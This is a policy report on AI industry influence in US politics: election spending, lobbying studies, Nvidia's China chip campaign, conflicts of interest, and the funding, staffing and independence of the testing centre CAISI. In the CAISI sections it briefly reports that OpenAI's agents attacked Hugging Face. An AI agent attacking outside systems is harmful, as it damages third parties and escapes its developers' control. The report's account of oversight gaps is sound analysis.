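Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 had won when NDTV Profit reported the results, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17, and ten won. These success rates of 85% and 59% are misleading because Leading the Future spread its money widely and supported many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway.

In its largest competitive race, Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost, although the state is strongly Republican. Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who each wrote a major state AI law.

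Donors may support a winning candidate who still disagrees with them on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, and more than half said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidates. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Opponents of regulation now faced much worse conditions than in 2025, though a national swing this large had many causes besides AI.

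A majority is also not enough to pass most laws. The Democrats are four votes short of the 60 they usually need to end a filibuster in the Senate, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election, "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." A group that wants to block a bill may need only 41 senators, so it can lose many elections and still block the bill.

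### Reconciling the election totals

Published totals for AI election money, which measure different things, range from about $50 million to more than $180 million. The highest comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

| Amount | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | Donations to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose donors, by September |
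| About $117 million | NDTV Profit | Spending by both networks: $63 million by Public First and $54 million by Leading the Future |
| $79 million | Stan | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Spending by both networks in the primaries |

Donations exceed spending partly because the groups did not use all the money. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election. The gap between $117 million and $79 million is harder to explain exactly. The larger figure relies on Public First's own accounts, and the smaller one covers only congressional races, so it leaves out spending such as the advertisements for Donalds. Issue advertising and the groups' running costs may account for much of the rest.

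A figure of $79 million is the best measure of what the super PACs spent on seats in Congress, because it comes from a tracker that the writer Molly White bases on election filings. That is a large sum, but Fairshake spent $166 million in the same elections, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

### Why companies spend so little

Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2025, more than any other large technology company. It reported about $51.2 billion in revenue that quarter, so it spent about $1 on lobbying for every $8,800 it took in.

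In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock was puzzled that companies spend so little on politics when government decisions can be worth billions to them. Perhaps the money does not buy much influence. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviews studies of campaign donations and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, donations had either no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected one. The paper concludes that most donors give as a way of taking part in politics, as they might support any other cause.

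But a small budget is also what we would expect if a little lobbying is enough. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites an estimate that Nvidia was losing $50 billion in sales to China. Suppose half of that would have been profit. Nvidia's lobbying budget of $4.9 million for 2025 would then pay for itself if it raised the chance of recovering those sales by just 0.02 percentage points:

$4.9 million ÷ $25 billion ≈ 0.0002, or 0.02%

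The low ratio of lobbying spending to revenue is poor evidence for or against capture. Nvidia might not gain by spending ten times as much, because the extra lobbyists would take the same arguments to the same officials. Companies with a shared interest may also leave the lobbying to one another, as the households did in the earlier example of free riding. The official totals exclude other ways of gaining influence, such as hiring former officials.

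### Research on who wins

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists directly compared money with results. They chose 98 issues on which lobbyists were working in Washington between 1999 and 2002, largely at random so that famous disputes would not dominate the sample. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, identified who was on each side and measured each side's resources. They then followed every issue for up to four years to see who got what they wanted.

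Policy did not change on roughly 60% of the issues. The side that spent more on lobbying or gave more in campaign donations won only about half the time. Having senior government officials as allies predicted success much better.

Baumgartner and his co-authors did not conclude that wealth is politically useless. Existing policy may already favour wealthy groups because of their past victories, in which case they need only prevent change. Large companies also often opposed each other, as Nvidia and Anthropic do on exports.

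Because AI companies had almost no specific duties in 2017, opponents of new duties had a large advantage before they spent any money. If most proposals fail regardless of which side has more money, the failure of an AI bill that companies lobbied against is only weak evidence that their lobbying caused it. However, the study covered only issues that people were already fighting over, so, like the three-part test, it would miss bills that nobody dared to introduce.

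Industry seems to do better with agencies. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied 40 rules that four federal agencies dealing with labour and transport wrote between 1994 and 2001. They read about 1,700 public comments, recorded whether the writer of each wanted more or less regulation, and compared the draft of each rule with the final version. Businesses and their associations sent more than half of the comments. The agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, especially when those commenters made up a larger share of the total. Other groups had no comparable effect.

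These results are closer to what capture theory predicts, but they may not apply to a subject as prominent as AI, because the rules were routine ones that attracted few comments. Businesses may also have persuaded agencies by pointing out real mistakes.

Together, the two studies suggest looking for industry influence where an agency already has the power to make detailed decisions, and where a company has allies at the top of government. The Bureau of Industry and Security has that power over AI chip exports.

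### Nvidia's campaign to sell chips to China

American export rules had prevented Nvidia from selling its H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models, in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, developed a close relationship with President Trump and lobbied for months to change this. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

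The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, then began approving buyers. The New York Times found that it had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy the chips or build servers with them. Some had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. Licensing records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 show that by 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD. Tencent was to receive 150,000 of these and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies.

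The New York Times also described apparent influence over enforcement. Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling chips. Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, and Commerce then handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The order of events doesn't prove otherwise, since an agency can have good reasons to pass a smuggling case to prosecutors. In November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies.

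This case comes closer to meeting the three-part test than anything in the lobbying totals. Policy clearly shifted in the direction Nvidia wanted, and Nvidia clearly intended the shift. Huang's access to the president months before the decision makes it plausible that the company caused part of the shift, as does the finding that senior allies matter more than money. Most of that access would not appear in a lobbying report.

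The rest of the test is less certain. Trump might have allowed the sales anyway because he wanted the revenue or a better trade relationship with China. People also disagree in good faith about whether the sales serve the public interest. Nvidia argued that selling to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while its critics thought the chips would strengthen China's military and its AI companies.

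Nvidia also gained less than one might expect from the approvals. None of the chips in the licensing records had shipped by May, and the company later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China. On 16 November 2026 Commerce issued an interim rule to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. House leaders of both parties also supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Nvidia used its access to win a major decision from a regulator, but it did not gain lasting control over export policy.

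## Influence through expertise, appointments and research funding

AI companies can influence government without campaign money, for example through Jensen Huang's access to President Trump. They also know more about their models than officials do, employ many of the people the government would like to hire, and pay for much of the research that officials read. Researchers have studied this influence through interviews, press reports and public comments, which are better for detecting attempts at influence than for measuring its effects.

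### What policy experts worried about

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, including one group interview, with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank staff and grant-makers. The researchers did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a list of channels through which industries influence government, then asked what was missing and which channels mattered most in AI policy.

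| Channel | Interviews | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies tell officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings and dinners with policymakers |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university laboratories and so shape what they study |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
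| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Executives dismiss experts outside industry as out of date |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles |

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and remedies officials consider. For instance, a company can publish its own safety policy before Congress drafts any legislation, and legislators may treat that policy as a starting point. A company can also turn a political argument into one about engineering details. The former staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

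Only one interviewee mentioned information overload, the flood of technical material that Wendy Wagner described. Four considered donations and gifts important, but the interviews predate the AI super PACs.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation or to weak regulation, such as a law that exempted particular companies or moved duties from developers to their customers. Others worried about enforcement, and one said that Facebook had allowed racially targeted housing advertisements for years because enforcement staff did not understand what was happening. Only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition, and one of them, an economist, thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

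Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured. Wei and colleagues caution against drawing that conclusion from their work.

Interviews are useful here because dinners and private meetings leave few records. But the figure of 15 out of 17 is the number of interviews in which agenda-setting came up as important, and it does not measure how often agenda-setting changed a policy. The sample was not random, and the questions concerned only harmful influence by companies. Some interviewees worked for groups that compete with companies for officials' attention, which may have affected their judgement. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would probably have struggled to agree on a definition of the public interest, which is the first part of the three-part test.

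### Counting influence in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for similar tactics in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection about regulation and capture that they had compiled themselves. For the other 75, they searched for coverage of AI policy around the British, South Korean and French AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. From 24,629 results, they kept only Reuters articles with relevant titles, narrowed these by hand to 181 and sampled 75.

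Their list has 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Two researchers coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, partly agreed on 44, and had none in common on 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on.

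The final count was 249 instances, and all but 11 articles contained at least one. Influence over knowledge and debate was the most common group, followed by evasion of the law, which includes ignoring or misinterpreting laws. The most frequent argument against regulation, found in 16 articles, was that it stifles innovation.

These counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles they had collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters articles. The list is also broader than regulatory capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. It includes breaking copyright law, which does not turn the law or its enforcement in a company's favour, and hyping products, which companies do for many reasons besides politics.

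Press coverage has its own biases. Journalists report lawsuits and summits more easily than quiet conversations, and industry may influence the coverage itself. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of AI reporting in the New York Times in which technology companies supplied 67% of quotations and civil society groups 6%. (Two of the interviewees in the study by Wei and colleagues, however, thought that some outlets were very hostile to the industry.)

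The study is most useful as a list of tactics to look for. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. A member of the team says in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* that they "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

### Who gives evidence to federal agencies

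Public comments are a better place to test information capture, because everyone's submissions are on record. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI that ten federal agencies had issued. They removed mass mailings and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664 comments. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, after checking the method against documents they had marked by hand.

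If companies were overwhelming agencies with technical evidence, business comments should contain more of it than other comments do. They contained less.

| Who commented | Sources cited, compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times as many |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times as many |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times as many |
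| Individuals | 0.6 times as many |

Businesses mostly cited websites as evidence, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as businesses, so companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers that have not yet passed peer review. This share did not differ reliably across the groups. Preprints can be excellent and are routine in AI research, but an official who relies on one cannot assume that independent experts have checked it.

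More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once. Just 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities, accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Preprints made up 64% of businesses' citations of their own research, compared with 39% for universities. That comparison rests on only 117 business citations, and the researchers present it as a subject for further study.

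These results count against the idea that companies win by offering better evidence in public comments. They are a weaker test of Wagner's theory, which is about volume, because Tran and colleagues compared comments of equal length and removed attachments such as reports, which might contain much of the text. If a company sends an agency 100 pages with 50 sources and a charity sends ten pages with 12, the charity cites more than twice as many sources per page, but the official still has to read ten times as much text from the company.

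Companies may also cite little because their most valuable knowledge is unpublished. A developer that describes its own training methods has no outside source to cite, and the agency has no easy way to check the description. This explanation would fit the complaint about information management in the interviews. The study could not show whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals had not led to rules.

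### David Sacks and the conflict-of-interest rules

David Sacks, a technology investor who hosted a fundraiser for Trump in 2024, is a clear recent example of an industry figure making AI policy. Trump named him the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency that December. Sacks remained a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded in 2017.

Sacks could do both because he was a special government employee, someone who works for the government for no more than 130 days in any 12 months. Only days worked count toward the limit, so the appointment itself can last much longer. He announced in March 2026 that he had used up his days. He moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology as co-chair, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. The council can only make recommendations, but its members include Huang, Mark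 Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor Marc Andreessen.

A federal criminal law bars officials, including special government employees, from working on matters that would directly affect their finances. Officials with such a conflict can sell the investments, stay out of the matter or obtain a waiver. Sacks and his firm sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related investments, and the White House gave him waivers for cryptocurrency and AI. In effect, its lawyers decided that his remaining interests were not large enough to compromise his work.

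Protos' *Trump crypto czar David Sacks exits role after 130 days* reports that The New York Times found Sacks still held more than 400 investments in cryptocurrency and AI firms while in office. Sacks rejected the newspaper's account and threatened legal action. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules for special government employees and that the claim of a conflict of interest was false.

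Sacks may well have complied with the law, since a waiver makes the work legal. But a waiver doesn't remove the financial interest, and the officials who granted his worked for the president who appointed him.

*AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against corporate influence, accuses Sacks of steering policy "to the benefit of industry". While he was in the post, the administration loosened limits on AI chip exports to China and opposed state regulation of AI, as parts of the industry wanted.

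It is harder to show that Sacks's investments, or the companies, caused the policy. He had the outlook of a technology investor before he entered government, and Trump chose him knowing it. Presidents who want light regulation tend to appoint people who believe in it, and those people tend to come from industry. The policy might have been the same if Sacks had sold everything. His case shows a serious conflict of interest, but it is weaker evidence of capture.

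### Moves between government and the companies

Other officials have moved in both directions:

- Michael Kratsios was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term. He then became a managing director of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, and returned in 2025 to run the White House science office.
- Sriram Krishnan went from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm, to the White House as senior policy adviser on AI.
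- Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025.
- A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a public policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums, as an interviewee told Wei and colleagues.

Birhane and colleagues found ten revolving-door cases, six of them American, in the articles they analyzed. In four of the ten, a public official held a stake in a company while in office.

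People who enter government generally may not work on specific matters involving their former employer for a year, unless the agency authorises it. President Biden's ethics pledge had extended this to two years for his appointees, but Trump revoked the pledge on his first day back in office. The one-year rule would keep a former Scale AI executive from working on a Scale AI contract, but not from writing a national strategy that affected every AI company, including Scale AI.

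People who leave government may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter that they personally handled. For one year, senior executive branch officials also may not lobby their old department, and senior Senate staff may not lobby the Senate. However, they can immediately advise colleagues who do lobby, for example on which staff to approach and which arguments had persuaded them in office.

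Research in other fields suggests that an AI official who hopes for a private-sector job could be lenient to please a future employer or strict to impress one. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and three colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who left for private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement beforehand, perhaps because it advertised their skill.

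The individual cases are also ambiguous. Kratsios already favoured light regulation of AI in Trump's first term, before he worked for Scale AI. Kelly went to the large developer that has most often supported regulation. Schumer's former aide may have helped Microsoft obtain its extra seat, but the order of events is the only evidence for this. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether the revolving door was a serious problem yet. Several expected it to grow once binding rules existed, since companies would compete to hire the people who wrote them.

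### Talent, computing power and research money

Government depends on industry for expertise partly because AI research has moved there. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, measures this shift. About 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry in 2004, and about 70% did in 2020. The share of the largest AI models built by industry rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

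Later figures use different definitions but also show industry's dominance. According to Stanford University's AI Index, industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and more than 90% in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that companies' share of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, though its data covered only a minority of the world's capacity.

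Public spending on AI research is small compared with industry's. Ahmed and his co-authors report that American agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI research in 2021, about as much as DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, alone had spent in 2019. In 2024 the National Science Foundation began a pilot programme to give academics access to AI computing power, but it relied partly on donated resources, including $30 million worth from Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft.

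An academic who wants to study a very large model may need a company's permission or its computers. Companies also sponsor PhD students and conferences and employ some professors part-time. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues about asking a small group of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and finding that a large share had.

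Company research grants can influence officials without changing any researcher's opinion. Suppose ten professors study whether AI developers need stricter rules, and five think they do while five think they don't. If companies give large grants only to the five who oppose stricter rules, those professors can hire more students and publish more papers. An official who reads the literature will then find that most papers oppose stricter rules, even though all ten professors wrote what they believe.

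The figures on talent and computing power show that officials depend on industry, but this dependence does not by itself amount to capture. Companies took the lead mainly because large models are expensive and commercially valuable, which explains their position without assuming that they were trying to deprive regulators of independent advice.

### Why regulators still need people from industry

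Banning such contacts would probably make regulation worse. In a brief for Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, von Knebel argues that effective oversight requires anticipating new risks, which perhaps only people close to frontier development can do. Regulators struggle to recruit these people because companies pay more. But von Knebel warns that if private companies become the only judges of what is true about AI, the public loses control and information capture becomes more likely.

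Officials with no technical knowledge have to accept whatever a company tells them, so they are not independent in any useful sense. Dickinson points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant companies, which have their own interests. A former Anthropic or OpenAI engineer working for the government might be the only person able to tell that a company's claim was false.

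Technical staff can also make rules milder for good reasons. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This could be because experts absorb industry's outlook or because they notice when a rule would not work. Telling which would require examining the particular rules they weakened.

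Some Senate staff who work on AI are not paid by the government. In late 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A senator's office that needs a company's money to employ an AI expert is in an awkward position when it regulates that company, even though the company has a legitimate interest in competent legislation.

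### Philanthropic money

Politico reported in 2023 that the foundation Open Philanthropy was backing the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that paid fellows to work on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has long treated catastrophic risks from AI as a priority. Critics complained that its money was drawing attention away from present harms such as discrimination.

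Organisations with an interest in AI policy also fund research on regulatory capture. The laboratory that led the study by Birhane and colleagues acknowledges grants from the MacArthur Foundation, the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative and Luminate, among others, and some of its funders also support groups that campaign for tighter control of technology companies. Wei was a fellow at RAND, a research organisation that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biological security. This funding does not make the findings wrong, but readers who discount research funded by Google have reason to be somewhat cautious here too.

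A foundation's influence is not regulatory capture in the strict sense, because the foundation is not a regulated industry and does not profit from the rules. The distinction is less clear for Open Philanthropy, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Officials who hear only from people worried about catastrophe could also make mistakes as serious for the public as those made by officials who hear only from companies.

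According to Politico, RAND staff helped draft the reporting requirement in Biden's 2023 executive order. If so, outside experts funded partly by a foundation helped write one of the few binding federal duties on AI research, even though AI companies had far more money.

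## Whether the government has the staff, money and powers to oversee AI developers

The reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order could help only if officials understood the reports and were able to act on them. That ability is called regulatory capacity, and it has five parts:

- legal power to make rules and punish breaches;
- money;
- skilled staff;
- access to information inside the companies;
- independence from the companies, and from politicians who want a particular answer.

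Weakness in one part can make the others useless. If an agency can fine a developer but employs nobody who understands its test results, it will probably fine the wrong company or nobody. An agency with excellent engineers but no power to demand documents can study only what a company chooses to show it. By late 2026 the federal government had a few very good AI specialists but was weak on the other four parts.

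### Congress without its technology office

Congress gives agencies their legal powers and money, so its own understanding of technology matters. From the early 1970s it had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose scientists and engineers explained technical subjects to members. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. The office published about 750 studies, which usually set out several policy options without recommending one.

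A new Republican majority stopped funding Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, when it cost about $22 million a year. The party had promised to shrink government and started with Congress, so the House also cut its committee staff by about a third. Some members complained that the office's studies arrived too late to affect votes, or favoured Democrats. AI companies had nothing to do with the closure, which happened 20 years before OpenAI was founded.

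The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later took over part of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment. It began technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. The Congressional Research Service also answers members' technical questions, and outside organisations pay for fellows in some offices. House appropriators proposed $6 million in 2019 to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, but the final budget left the money out. Congress never repealed the 1972 statute that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it.

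In November 2026, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that when an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services to find out why. This is sensible in the circumstances, but some of those contacts may work for the company whose system malfunctioned. The incoming Democratic leadership has also considered a special House panel on AI, but some future committee chairs have lobbied against it to keep the subject for their own committees.

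### Old statutes after *Loper Bright*

If Congress does not pass a law on AI, an agency can try to apply an older one. The Supreme Court made this harder in June 2024 with its decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

Since 1984, courts had followed a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. If a statute was silent or ambiguous on a question, judges had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency, even if they would have read the law differently. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, a case about a fisheries agency that made herring boats pay for the government observers they carried. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to accept it.

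Suppose a 1970s statute lets an agency set safety rules for dangerous "equipment", and the agency decides that an AI model is equipment. If a judge finds this interpretation reasonable but not the best one, the agency would now lose, although it would have won before 2024.

The reporting duty in Biden's order faced this kind of risk. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring developers to report on large training runs every quarter, but it never finished the rule, so no court considered it. A company could have argued that a power to survey the defence industry did not extend to general-purpose chatbots. After *Loper Bright*, the judge would not have owed any deference to the agency's answer. (A separate doctrine, which the Court applied to power-station emissions in 2022, requires clear permission from Congress for rules of great economic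 and political importance.)

Congress can still openly give an agency discretion. If a statute told BIS to set "appropriate" security standards for frontier models, a court would check that the agency had stayed within that power and explained its reasoning, but would leave it a good deal of choice. At the oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan cited AI as a subject on which Congress cannot foresee every question. The decision therefore makes it more important for Congress to draft statutes carefully, which is difficult with little technical staff.

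The ruling can also work against the industry. If an agency claimed that an old communications statute allowed it to override state AI laws, judges would not have to defer to that interpretation either.

### CAISI's history

CAISI is the government's main centre for testing AI models, but it has no power to regulate them. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Because Congress did not create it by statute, later administrations were free to reshape it. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements to let the institute test important new models before and after release.

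Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and focused its mission more on competition and national security. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed the centre's five areas of work. Two were about spreading American AI at home and abroad, one was about tracking competition with China, and two were about deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. Even so, the centre's testing seems to have changed less than its stated mission. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with the centre who said it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden.

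The centre then had a turbulent 2026:

- **April:** The White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him.
- **May:** Commerce took down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.
- **June:** Administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models.
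- **July:** Fall resigned after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head as well.
- **Autumn:** The administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump started calling AI "super intelligence".
- **November:** News broke that its staff had been asked to answer informally to a White House office.

Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising this. The White House had given David Sacks waivers to work on AI policy while he still held investments in AI companies, so its objection to Burns looks more like hostility to Anthropic than concern about industry ties in general, though a rule against hiring people from the industry would be a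 reasonable precaution against capture.

Fall's departure may have been less dramatic. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce official described the appointment as temporary from the start. A spokesperson confirmed the resignation on 20 July, the day OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. CAISI, the government's testing centre, had no permanent leader when the most serious AI accident so far became public, and it still had none in November.

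### Money and staff

Congress gave CAISI $10 million a year for fiscal years 2024 through 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre is also receiving a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund over two years, so it has about $15 million to spend this year. By comparison, Meta spent more than $10 million on federal lobbying in six months of 2026.

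The administration wants to spend more on AI testing. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, from spring 2026, NIST requests an extra $16 million for CAISI, which would raise the center's funding from $11 million to $27 million. NIST's overall budget would fall by more than half, although about two-thirds of that cut comes from ending one-off projects that Congress had added. The increase for CAISI despite the overall cut suggests that the administration is not trying to starve its AI testers of money.

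The number of people at CAISI is harder to establish. NIST had 93 posts for all its AI work in 2026, and its budget does not list CAISI's separately. CAISI accounts for about a fifth of the AI money, so a proportionate share would be about 18 posts. This is a rough estimate, because computing costs and salaries may be divided differently. The administration asked for 34 more posts, mostly for scientists and engineers.

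The staff are well regarded and include Paul Christiano, who led research at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. But a handful of experts can't study every important model thoroughly when several companies release new ones every few months.

In June the House science committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish CAISI in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate budget law, and the amount is less than the $27 million the administration had requested.

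Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient. He offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. Transformer also gives a procedural reason: House appropriators had set a $20 million ceiling, and a rule prevents bills from authorising more. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the larger amount.

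### What CAISI is able to find out

CAISI depends on companies' consent for information about their models. It cannot require a developer to hand over a model, answer questions or report an accident, and it cannot make anyone act on its findings. An agreement to test models before release would not naturally cover an internal model, such as the research model behind the Hugging Face attack.

Other parts of the government do not have to consult CAISI either. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, one of which the centre had apparently tested only days earlier. Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers.

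The science of testing is also immature, so more access would not solve every problem. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) quotes Sayash Kapoor, an AI evaluation researcher, who gives the example of an agent booking a flight. Older tests would check only whether the agent booked the right flight, and would miss a serious mistake along the way, such as sending the passenger's passport details to the wrong company. To find such a mistake, a tester has to examine every step the agent took, and there is no standard way to do this.

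Congress might hesitate to give CAISI the power to approve models because a badly designed test could pass a dangerous model or block a safe one. That risk is a poor reason to deny the centre access to accident records, because officials can learn from those without a perfect test.

### Independence from companies and from the White House

CAISI's official duties can conflict. NIST describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research. The centre is also supposed to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. If its staff found a serious weakness in an American model while a European regulator was considering restrictions on that model, publishing the finding would help the public, but it would also help the regulator the centre is supposed to resist.

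Political pressure has been more visible than pressure from companies. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, says that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing while they carried out an executive order on model testing that Trump had just signed. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security concerns to count for more in evaluations. Other officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

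The halt was not quite complete, since NIST later posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, after the reported instruction to stop. Officials may have objected mainly to reports on American models, but one assessment is too little evidence to be sure. The administration's budget request had set a target of eight published evaluations in 2027 if Congress provided the extra money and four if it did not.

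A tester might reasonably give a detailed report on how a model finds software weaknesses only to the developer and the security agencies, since it could help criminals. But this would not justify withholding a general summary of how safe the model is. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it, so outsiders couldn't judge even the method.

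The report of informal White House supervision comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. So far there is no public example of the White House changing a test result.

The FTC's position has also become less clear, because the agency can investigate AI companies for deception while its chairman helps run a body that promotes American leadership in AI. Trump announced this "Super Intelligence Force" in October. Its leaders include the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

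### Comparison with the British institute

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute does similar work with much more money. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer gives the British institute almost six times CAISI's funding. The two ratios probably differ because they use different American totals:

8 × $10 million = $80 million

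6 × $15 million = $90 million

The first calculation leaves out the technology loan and the second includes this year's half of it. Both suggest a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The institute has itself advertised funding of £66 million a year, which is about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. (The UK AI Security Institute also reports £27 million for its Alignment Project, but that is a research fund shared with partners and not a measure of its yearly budget.)

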